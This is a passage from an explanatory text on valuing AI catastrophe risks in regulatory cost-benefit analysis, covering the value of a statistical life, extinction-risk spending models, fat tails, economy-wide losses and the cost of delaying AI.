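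The choice between counting stolen money as a loss and treating it as a transfer can decide whether a policy appears worthwhile. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026) compared fraud before and after the British reimbursement rule took effect in October 2024. Losses fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year, while banks and other payment companies spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Frontier Economics counted the whole fall as a benefit and found a net gain of £17 million to £29 million a year. If it had treated the stolen money as a transfer, the policy would have shown a net cost of £44 million to £56 million a year, before counting any reduction in distress or other resource savings.

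Frontier Economics could not separate the rule's effect from everything else that influences fraud. It thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because AI and the growth of online payments would otherwise have increased losses. But some criminals may have moved to frauds that the rule does not cover, which would make the benefit smaller.

The distinction between transfers and real losses usually matters less for cyberattacks. A ransom is a transfer, but a week of lost production at a factory is a real loss from which no criminal gains.

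### From small losses to large ones

An analyst might try to estimate catastrophic harm by extrapolating from recorded losses. Florêncio and Herley describe losses with a Pareto distribution, in which losses above a given size become rarer by a constant factor each time that size rises tenfold. The factor is about 21 if losses are as unequal as US household wealth, and about 11 at the greater inequality they found in FBI complaints.

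Suppose a country has 10,000 losses a year of at least $200,000 each. A $200 billion loss is a million times larger, or six tenfold steps up, so the analyst divides by the factor six times. A factor of 21 implies one such loss in about 8,000 years, with an expected cost of about $25 million a year. A factor of 11 implies one in about 200 years, or about $1 billion a year. The data might fit both patterns quite well over the range where losses occur, yet the second expected cost is about 40 times the first.

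Neither figure belongs in an assessment, because the pattern can't continue up to $200 billion, which is more than any fraud victim has to lose. A disaster of that size would have to harm many people through a common cause, such as the failure of software they all use, and records of separate losses contain little evidence about common causes.

If 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a shutdown every year, and their risks are independent, about ten shut down in a typical year. If they all depend on one supplier that fails once a century on average, the long-run average is still ten a year, but none shut down in most years and all 1,000 do when the supplier fails. In that case, ten years of records would have a 90 percent chance of containing no shutdowns.

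The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly probability has been constant since ChatGPT's release four years ago, the record rules out only probabilities above about 53 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At 53 percent a year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of four years without a catastrophe. The probability may also have changed as AI improved.

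Present losses are more useful for estimating parts of a larger event. Insurance claims can show what a day without computers costs a hospital or a factory, and fraud records can show how quickly criminals adopt a new tool and which defenses stop them. An analyst could estimate the rough size of a large outage by multiplying the daily cost from claims by the number of organizations that share a supplier, but this wouldn't give the outage's probability. Fraud records help even less with an attack using a biological weapon, because cloning a voice requires none of the materials or laboratory skills that such an attack would.

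## Putting a money value on mass deaths

Deaths account for most of the harm in the testing rule example. The $200 billion event could consist of 10,000 deaths valued at $13 million each ($130 billion), plus $70 billion of damage and lost output. The $13 million is close to the official US value of a statistical life (VSL), the money value of preventing one expected death. Economists developed the VSL for dangers such as car crashes and unsafe workplaces, where each person faces a very small risk. It still works for an event that kills 10,000 people in a large country, but it becomes unreliable when most of the population might die.

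### Where the VSL comes from

Suppose 10,000 workers take jobs that carry an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year, and each earns $1,300 a year more than in a similar but safer job. On average the extra risk kills one of them a year, and together they receive $13 million for bearing it:

VSL = $1,300 ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = $13 million

None of the workers has agreed to die for $13 million. The figure adds up many small trades between money and risk.

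US agencies rely mainly on wage comparisons like this one, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay for more safety, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Wage comparisons can mislead if workers don't know how dangerous their jobs are. Surveys also have problems, and *The Green Book 2026* (2026), from the UK government, advises analysts to use them only where they lack robust evidence from people's actual choices.

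The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the current VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes rise. At $14.2 million per death, the example event would do $212 billion of harm.

The British equivalent is the Value of a Prevented Fatality. The Green Book refers analysts to the Department for Transport's data book for the figure, which in recent years has been a little over £2 million, or roughly $3 million. A British analyst would value the same 10,000 deaths at about $30 billion and the whole event at about $100 billion, half the American total. Incomes and methods differ between the two countries, but the gap is still a reason not to treat either figure as a measurement of what a life is worth.

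### From 10,000 deaths to everyone

The VSL depends on how much each person's risk changes, and a disaster can kill many people while adding very little to anyone's risk. In the optimistic version of the testing rule, the yearly probability of the event falls by 0.4 percentage points, which lowers the yearly risk of dying for each of 330 million Americans by about 1 in 8 million. At a VSL of $13 million, that reduction is worth $1.58 per person, or $520 million for the whole country. The risk is much smaller than those in most wage studies, so the usual worries about large risks do not apply.

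They do apply to larger disasters. The table counts only deaths and uses the pessimistic version of the rule, which lowers the yearly probability by 0.08 percentage points.

| American deaths in the event | Value of the deaths | Yearly benefit of the rule | Benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $130 billion | $104 million | $0.32 |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | $10.4 billion | $32 |
| 33 million | $429 trillion | $343 billion | $1,040 |
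| 330 million | $4,290 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $10,400 |

With a million deaths, even the pessimistic version of the rule has benefits about twenty times its $500 million cost. An analyst can't simply choose a row with more deaths, however, because every row uses the same 1 percent yearly probability before the rule, and a larger disaster is presumably less likely.

In the last row, the value of the deaths is almost 140 times the yearly output of the US economy. Critics reasonably ask what such a number can mean, since people cannot pay more than they own. An analyst uses the number only after multiplying it by a small change in probability. The result is $10,400 per person, which many people could pay, though not easily and not every year.

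Multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the change in risk gives the wrong answer when that change is large. Suppose someone spends $56,000 a year, expects to live another 40 years, has a VSL of $13 million, and gains less from each extra dollar as their spending rises. A common formula gives each year of this person's life a well-being of 6.8 − 1/c, where c is spending as a multiple of today's level and death counts as zero. The table shows the share of spending they would give up every year for the rest of their life to avoid an immediate risk of death, and the lifelong raise that would persuade them to accept it.

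| Risk of death | Payment if the VSL scaled up in proportion | Payment the person would make | Raise needed to accept the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 58% | 37% | 180% |
| 50% | 290% | 74% | No sum is enough |
| 100% | 580% | 85% | No sum is enough |

Up to a risk of about 1 percent, the VSL is a good approximation of both what the person would pay to avoid the risk and the compensation the person would demand to accept it. At 10 percent, it overstates the payment by more than half and greatly understates the compensation. Above about 15 percent, no raise would be enough for the person to accept the risk. An analyst who values a large risk therefore has to decide whether the public should pay to be safe or those who create the danger should compensate the public.

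The UK government similarly describes the Value of a Prevented Fatality as the value of a small change in risk, and does not intend it for emergencies or rescues. If officials knew that an attack would hit a particular town tomorrow, they should not decide whether to evacuate it by multiplying the number of residents by £2 million. An impact assessment for an AI rule is usually done before anyone knows whether the event will happen or who would die.

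### Ten thousand deaths at once

Another objection is that 10,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 10,000 deaths in separate accidents. A British railway valuation from 2002 seems to reflect this view, although it does not isolate a premium for deaths that occur together. In July 2002 a transport minister told Parliament that Railway Safety, an industry body, valued each prevented death at £3.46 million in accidents with multiple deaths, or where a risk was close to intolerable (Hansard, 2002). The department's ordinary value for a road or rail death was £1.14 million at slightly older prices, according to a second answer from the same day (Hansard, 2002). The higher value was about three times as large, but it also covered people who faced unusually high risks alone.

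A mass disaster is worse than the same number of unrelated deaths largely because it causes further losses. Hospitals run out of beds, so patients with other illnesses die too. Towns lose their teachers and engineers, and some children lose both parents. An analyst can estimate these effects individually and add them to the total. Raising the value of a statistical life to reflect them as well would count them twice.

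A premium on the deaths themselves would also lead agencies to save fewer people for the same money. If an agency tripled a $13 million VSL for deaths in a catastrophe, it would be willing to spend $390 million to save ten people from one. The same money could save 30 people from ordinary accidents at $13 million each. Some voters might still want the premium because they fear catastrophes more or are risk-averse. It seems better to value every death equally in the main estimate and show the premium as a sensitivity test.

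The value placed on a death may also depend on how the person dies. Shulman and Thornley point out that the EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended higher values for cancer deaths than for accidental ones, because death from cancer is usually more unpleasant. They suggest that the same reasoning applies to deaths from an engineered pandemic or a nuclear winter. That argument would justify a higher value even if an engineered virus killed only one person.

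### Jones on spending to prevent extinction

The VSL applies most directly to AI catastrophe when it is used to calculate how much a country should spend to avoid extinction. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with a VSL of $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000). If the risk would arise only once within 10 or 20 years, the country could reasonably spread the spending over that time, at 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Less spending would be justified if it removed only part of the risk.

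Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up about 4 percent of GDP. The comparison shows that a country will accept large losses to avoid deaths, though Jones acknowledges that it doesn't show 4 percent was the right amount.

The model behind the paper has one representative person, who divides income y between consumption and spending x on reducing the risk. At the end of a period of several years, extinction occurs once with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximize:

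u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the well-being from consumption, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar produces as much benefit through a lower risk of death as it would have produced through consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a formula for s, the share of income to spend:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

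The first term on the right, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The other two terms are the risk itself and the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones considers 0.01, 1 percent and 180 plausible lower bounds for the three terms, which give an answer of 1.8 percent.

For the full results, Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that each additional dollar removes less than the one before:

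δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

N is the number of people, and α measures how effectively their spending reduces risk. Jones sets α by asking how much of the removable risk the country would eliminate if it spent a year's GDP.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
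| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Weight on next year's well-being relative to this year's | 0.99 | Fixed |
| Value placed on future generations | None | Fixed |

With the baseline inputs, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The share falls to 8.3 percent if the VSL is $5 million, and to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk can be removed. Jones explains the result using a rougher approximation that gives 40 percent, but notes that it is not valid for spending that large.

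Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from its range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP was justified in 65.1 percent of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33.1 percent, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, spending at least 1 percent was justified in 86.5 percent of the simulations.

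The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the VSL it starts from. At $85,000 of output per person a year, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. With a VSL of $10 million, the resulting 0.33-percentage-point fall in risk is worth about $33,000. The plan would cost about four times its benefit, so it can't be the best one. In the equations, ten years of spending reduce the risk, but consumption appears to fall for only one year.

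If the person bears the cost in all ten years, the first dollar spent yields less than 50 cents of benefit at the baseline inputs, and the best amount to spend is zero. A rough recalculation over the same ranges suggests that some spending is justified in about one simulation in six, instead of two in three. Jones's headline result therefore seems too strong for the model as it stands, but this does not affect the simple calculation at the start of the paper.

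The case for spending 1 percent of GDP then depends on how much the first dollars lower the risk of extinction. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. On the baseline curve, the first $310 billion lowers the risk by only about 0.0035 percentage points. That looks too pessimistic, since a government would presumably start with the cheapest and most useful measures. A reduction of 0.05 points would be worth about $1.65 trillion at a $10 million VSL, before discounting. Nobody has measured which of these two reductions is closer to the truth.

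Jones's question is also much broader than the one in an impact assessment. The testing rule's $500 million is less than 0.002 percent of GDP. Even if the country should spend $310 billion a year on AI safety, an agency would still have to show that this particular rule reduces the risk enough to justify its cost.

### Shulman and Thornley's case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley price a specific set of measures and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on prevention than governments now spend. They address longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future and often argue for preventing extinction because of the enormous number of people who could live later. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government that fully accepted this argument would have to impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions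 in risk, and that voters would reject such a policy.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Using published estimates, mainly those of the philosopher Toby Ord, they put an American's risk of dying in one of these over a decade at about 1 percent. They then propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgment, lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

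1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of 9 billion, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefit comes ten years later, a 7 percent discount rate reduces it to $646 billion.

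The benefit still exceeds the cost by $246 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Their share is worth about $517 billion, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test even if an analyst ignores everyone born later.

Shulman and Thornley also chose a low VSL and a high discount rate. With the current VSL of $14.2 million and a 3 percent rate, the same reduction in risk would be worth about $1.9 trillion. The change in each person's risk is only about five times the 1-in-10,000 change typical in VSL studies, which is small enough for the VSL to remain a fair guide.

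The weakest premise is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a very large number of worlds that fit the evidence about ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. The reduction is about a twentieth of the 1.85 percent risk they estimate for the decade. If the risk were ten times smaller and the measures removed the same fraction of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion and the measures would fail a cost-benefit test.

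In addition, nearly all of the $319.6 billion in itemized costs is for pandemic defenses such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance receive up to $10 billion, about 3 percent. A package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if some of its parts would fail, so the result does not show that any AI measure is worthwhile.

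Measures can also make one another less valuable. In the paper's illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of escaping control and then a 10 percent chance of ending civilization, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first probability, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either one alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. An agency that credited its AI rule with the full half point when other measures were already in place would report twice the rule's true benefit.

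Shulman and Thornley make a second argument, about pandemics, that doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. By that estimate, reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that severe have happened about once a century. AI catastrophes have no such record, so the argument supports an AI rule only to the extent that the rule prevents pandemics.

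### Foreign lives

A global catastrophe on Shulman and Thornley's definition would kill about 183 million Americans, who would make up less than 4 percent of all deaths. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, an American agency would leave the other 96 percent out of its main total. British appraisals likewise count effects on UK residents. An analyst in any one country therefore counts only a small part of the benefit of preventing such a catastrophe.

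Governments have reasons to put their own residents first, since those residents pay for the rule and elect the people who make it. But if every country counts only its own residents' deaths, they may all reject a measure that would benefit each of them. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion program that lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The program costs more than the $646 billion it is worth to the United States, but a group of countries could share the cost so that each gains more than it pays.

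An analyst who counts foreign deaths must choose a value for them. The VSL rises with income and averages roughly $4 million across the world's countries. A million deaths abroad would count as $4 trillion at that average and $14.2 trillion at the American figure. Adjusting the value for income reflects what people in each country can afford to pay for safety, but it gives an American rule less credit for saving a poor foreigner than a rich one. US agencies avoid this problem at home by applying one national average to everybody. A separate account of foreign effects could do the same, and also give the number of deaths so that readers can apply their own value.

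### Future people

The VSL covers only people who can trade money for safety, which excludes people who do not yet exist. Jones tests what happens if the present generation cares about one future generation of the same size. Jones assumes that a newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of today's average adult, which triples the total value at stake. The best spending share rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Both figures have the problem with yearly costs described above, but tripling the benefit would matter in any version of the model. An analyst who also counted later generations could make the benefit almost as large as desired by assuming a longer future.

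Shulman and Thornley avoid this by counting what living people are willing to pay to benefit future people. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things that do little for the present generation, such as shelters whose occupants could rebuild civilization. The Department of Justice set some precedent when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

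This approach fits existing practice better than assigning a value to trillions of possible lives, and it limits the total. It also makes the value placed on future people's interests depend on how generous the present generation is. The choice will not matter for most AI rules, because the events they address, such as one that kills 10,000 people, would not end the human future. For rules that would reduce the risk of extinction, where the choice does matter, an analyst should show the result with and without future generations.

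### The thresholds in AI laws

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, appears to use the same two thresholds.

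At the current American VSL, 50 deaths are worth $710 million, and $1 billion is the value of about 70 deaths. SB 53's two thresholds are therefore roughly consistent if all the victims die. But the law also counts serious injuries. If a serious injury is worth a tenth of a death, 50 injuries are worth only $71 million. Any federal bill with the same numbers would have a much higher threshold if it counted only deaths.

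The law also leaves out harm that a cost-benefit analysis would include. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of property damage would cause about $1.5 billion of harm but meet neither threshold. Lost wages and output do not count as property damage, and thousands of separate frauds do not count as a single incident. Legislators may have good reasons for these omissions, since developers need a simple test of which risks to plan for and the law does not require anyone to compare the total harm with a cost.

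An agency should not use the threshold as its estimate of the harm. If the testing rule prevented only events that killed 50 people and did no other damage, it would have to prevent about seven of them every ten years to cover its cost of $500 million a year.

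## Putting a money value on economy-wide losses

The $200 billion event in the testing rule example causes 10,000 deaths and $70 billion of damage and lost output. Adding up repair bills would give a poor estimate of the $70 billion. When software that many companies share stops working, it may break no equipment, and most of the cost is goods and services that nobody produces until it works again.

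### Lost output and recovery time

Economists measure a company's output by its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other companies. Adding up lost sales would count some losses twice. If a bakery loses $100 of bread sales and therefore doesn't buy $40 of flour, the bakery and the mill together lose $140 of sales but only $100 of output.

US output is about $31 trillion a year, or $85 billion a day. Suppose a failure stops 4 percent of it for a week, and production then recovers steadily over four weeks. The loss is:

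4% × $85 billion × (7 + 28 ÷ 2) days = about $71 billion

The recovery costs twice as much as the week of shutdown. If recovery took eight weeks instead of four, the total would be $119 billion. A rule requiring companies to keep tested backups could therefore prevent a lot of harm, even if failures were just as frequent.

Some lost output is only delayed. If a car factory catches up by working overtime, the analyst subtracts the value of the cars it builds later from the loss and adds the extra wages. Other output, such as the meals a restaurant would have served last week, can't be made up. If the event destroys equipment, the analyst should count the cost of replacing it and the output lost until the replacement is working. Adding everything the old equipment would ever have produced would be double counting, because its price already reflects that future output.

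Losses from knock-on failures are harder to estimate. Suppose a payment service produces 0.1 percent of national output, and shops and other businesses producing 5 percent can't operate without it. If it stops, the country could lose 5.1 percent of its output, 51 times what the service itself produces. Analysts often trace such effects with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. These tables can understate the losses, because a company may spend very little on something it can't do without.

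To cause the $70 billion of losses in the example, an AI incident would have to be almost thirty times as costly as the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. In October 2025 the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that grades cyberattacks by their cost, estimated the attack's cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (roughly $2.5 billion), within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It modeled the profit the company lost and the fixed costs it kept paying while its factories were idle, then added the losses of suppliers and dealers. In all, the attack affected more than 5,000 organizations. Production had not fully recovered at the time, so the estimate depended partly on an assumed recovery date.

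### Risk aversion

When a loss would take a large share of people's consumption, the expected dollar loss understates the harm. People who become poorer give up luxuries first and necessities last, so each additional dollar they lose hurts more. Economists measure how quickly this harm grows with a number called relative risk aversion, η. At η = 3, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a person whose consumption has halved. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, report that research in finance and macroeconomics puts η at 2 to 5, or higher.

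The usual formula for well-being from consumption C is C^(1−η) ÷ (1−η). If there is a probability p of losing a share L of consumption, the largest share w worth paying to remove the risk is:

w = 1 − [1 − p + p(1 − L)^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η))

With η = 3 and a 1 percent chance of losing half of all consumption, the square bracket is 0.99 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03. That makes w equal to 1 − 1/√1.03, or about 1.5 percent, compared with an expected loss of 0.5 percent. If the loss is 90 percent, the bracket is 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, and removing the risk is worth about 29 percent of consumption.

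| Loss, with a 1% chance | Expected loss | Worth paying, η = 2 | Worth paying, η = 3 | Worth paying, η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.99% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 0.90% | 8.3% | 29% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 50% | 90% | 97% |

Risk aversion hardly matters for a purely financial loss of $200 billion, which is less than 1 percent of annual US output. If everyone shared the loss, setting η to 3 would add about 1 percent to its expected cost.

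Preventing a loss is worth much more if the loss would fall on a few people than if everyone would share it. Suppose the event has a 1 percent chance of happening, and 1 percent of the population would each lose 90 percent of their consumption. For a person who doesn't know who the victims would be, the expected loss is 0.009 percent of consumption, but removing the risk is worth 0.49 percent, about 55 times as much. Insurance or disaster relief that spread the loss across the country would eliminate nearly all of that difference. An agency worried about ruinous losses to a few people should therefore include compensation among its alternatives.

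### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The larger the possible loss, the more its value depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1 percent chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01 percent chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. At η = 3, these outcomes add 1, 10 and 100 to the bracketed term in the formula, and the sum grows without limit as further outcomes are included. If each outcome were instead a thousand times less likely than the one before, they would add 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the sum would approach a finite limit.

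A distribution is fat-tailed if probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are almost unavoidable for unprecedented disasters, because analysts have to estimate how widely outcomes vary without any observations of the extremes. Allowing for that ignorance turns even a thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed one. As the scale of a disaster increases, its probability then falls more slowly than the value of an extra dollar rises. The expected value of that dollar therefore has no upper limit, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce the risk slightly.

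In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) objects that an extra dollar may be worth a very large but not infinite amount to people with almost nothing. In Pindyck's simplified example, warming of T degrees leaves people with 1/(1 + T) of their consumption, and η is 2. The example uses a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of T, both with about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5 degrees. An extra dollar is worth 1 if there is no warming. The table shows its expected value when the value of an extra dollar stops rising beyond a given loss.

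| Loss beyond which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 91% of consumption | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 99% | 13 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 298 |
| No limit | 13 | Infinite |

If losses are limited to 91 percent, the shape of the tail makes almost no difference, which supports Pindyck. But raising the limit to 99.9 percent increases the fat-tailed result more than twentyfold. Weitzman anticipated Pindyck's argument in his 2009 paper, where he limits the loss using something like a value of a statistical life for a whole civilization and warns that the result then depends on that value, which nobody knows. At η = 2, valuing civilization at 100 times yearly consumption per person puts the limit at a 99 percent loss, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts the limit at 99.9 percent.

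Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that under the unlimited version, society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. He also finds that past collapses in consumption do not seem to have a fat enough tail for the theorem to hold. This second objection is weaker for AI, because past wars and depressions contain little information about a new technology.

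Nordhaus's most useful point for a regulator is that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they add nothing to a rule's benefit. An agency could check whether extreme cases are driving its result with a procedure Nordhaus describes for earthquake building codes. It would work out the best rule for events with at least a 1 percent chance a year, then do so again with the threshold lowered to 0.1 percent, and again at 0.01 percent. If the best rule stops changing, the agency can leave out the remaining extremes. Otherwise, it has no reliable estimate of the net benefit and should report that.

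### Why catastrophe policies can't be assessed one at a time

Martin and Pindyck show that it can be a mistake for a government facing several catastrophes to assess a policy for each one separately and adopt every policy that passes a cost-benefit test. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them, and η is 2. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, now and in the future.

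Preventing either catastrophe while the other is still to come is worth 40 percent of consumption. Each policy costs 35 percent, so each passes on its own. But preventing both is worth only 60 percent, because people who have already given up a large share of consumption suffer more from each further sacrifice. Once society has paid for the first policy, the second is worth 33 percent of what remains and still costs 35 percent, so the best choice is to prevent exactly one.

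Preventing the first catastrophe would be worth 33 percent of consumption if it were the only threat. The threat of the second raises that to 40 percent, because people expect to be poorer and so value what they have left more highly.

For any number of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck convert each policy's benefit w and cost τ, both shares of consumption, into units of well-being:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

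The best set of policies is the one with the highest value of (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s), where B is a policy's benefit and K is its cost. Because benefits add while costs multiply, each policy a government adopts raises the standard the next one has to meet. Choosing the most valuable policy first doesn't always work. In one example with three catastrophes, the best plan is to prevent the two less serious ones and accept the worst.

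Martin and Pindyck apply the method to rough figures for seven threats: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. When risk aversion (η) is 2, society should prevent all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. When η is 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Climate joins the list of threats to prevent because a catastrophe is unlikely but very damaging, and greater risk aversion gives the most weight to the worst losses. Martin and Pindyck describe several of the inputs as speculative, so how the list changes with η is more informative than either list.

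At $500 million a year, the testing rule is far too small to affect the value of other policies, so an agency can assess it alone. Programs that cost several percent of national income, like the AI safety spending that Jones considers, do affect the value of other policies, as do many smaller policies combined. If preventing each of a large number of identical catastrophes is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, society should prevent only 17 of them at η = 2, and only 9 at η = 3.

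### The value of AI that a rule delays

An AI rule can also make the country poorer by delaying or preventing useful products. An assessment should count these lost benefits as costs of the rule and measure them on the same scale as the harm the rule prevents.

Critics often argue that regulation causes economy-wide losses but don't estimate their size. In *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), Levine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites projections by Goldman Sachs and others that AI could raise global GDP by 2 to 10 percent in the next few years. Those projections cover AI as a whole, and Levine doesn't estimate how much of the gain any particular law would prevent. Levine also blames regulation for much of Europe's weakness in technology, noting that the seven largest US technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the EU's seven largest. This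 comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to regulation, since the two economies also differ in their capital markets, languages and much else.

An agency could make a rough estimate for its own rule. Suppose AI raises US output by 5 percent over ten years in equal yearly steps, each adding about $155 billion to annual output. If testing delayed all of that growth by one month, the country would lose about $13 billion in each of the ten years. A one-day delay would cost about $425 million a year, nearly as much as the cost of complying with the testing rule.

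This overstates the cost of a delay. Companies would keep using the models they already had, and much of the growth probably comes from people learning to use existing tools. Developers can also run some tests while they finish other work. If a tenth of the growth depends on when new models come out, a day's delay costs about $43 million a year. A week's delay would then cost about $300 million, which would cancel the net benefit of the testing rule even in its optimistic version. An assessment that counted only compliance costs would leave out this loss.

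Accounting for risk aversion lets analysts compare such gains with a catastrophe. At η = 3, a 10 percent rise in consumption would offset a 7 percent chance of losing half of it, but only a 0.2 percent chance of losing 90 percent. Large economic gains can therefore justify a considerable risk of a severe recession without justifying a small risk of collapse.

### How fast to adopt a technology that might cause a disaster

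Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the tradeoff between growth and the risk of disaster. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, after which some sectors that use it can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so waiting is a useful way to learn about the risk.

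In the paper's numerical example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, starting from the same quality. The initial probability that the new technology will ever cause a disaster is 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to occur, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

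By year 20, the new technology produces 13 percent more than the old one, and the probability of an eventual disaster has fallen to about 8 percent. For a sector where the damage would equal its output, the calculation is:

- The chance that the disaster arrives that year is 8.4% × 5%, or 0.42 percent.
- The chance that it arrives and the sector can't switch back is half of that, 0.21 percent.
- Being stuck would cost the sector all the net output it could have produced with the old technology, which is worth 50 times a year's output.
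- The expected loss is 0.21% × 50, or about 11 percent of a year's output.

The 13 percent gain is larger than the expected loss, so this sector should switch. In a sector where the damage would be five times output, the expected loss is about 78 percent, so that sector should wait. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

In this model, full adoption takes almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year. A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with its capabilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less than avoiding permanent harm. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, a better technology should spread faster.

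Unregulated companies switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider sector-specific taxes on using the technology, and bans in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

The long delays depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The new technology starts out no better than the old, so waiting sacrifices almost no output in the early years. Delaying an AI system that is already much more productive would sacrifice more. People in the model also learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, delaying adoption everywhere also delays finding out whether it is safe, and a trial in a few sectors might be better. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge these limits, and add that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best. A testing rule that prevented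 misuse could therefore bring some of AI's benefits forward, and an agency could count that as a benefit of the rule.

### Frequent accidents

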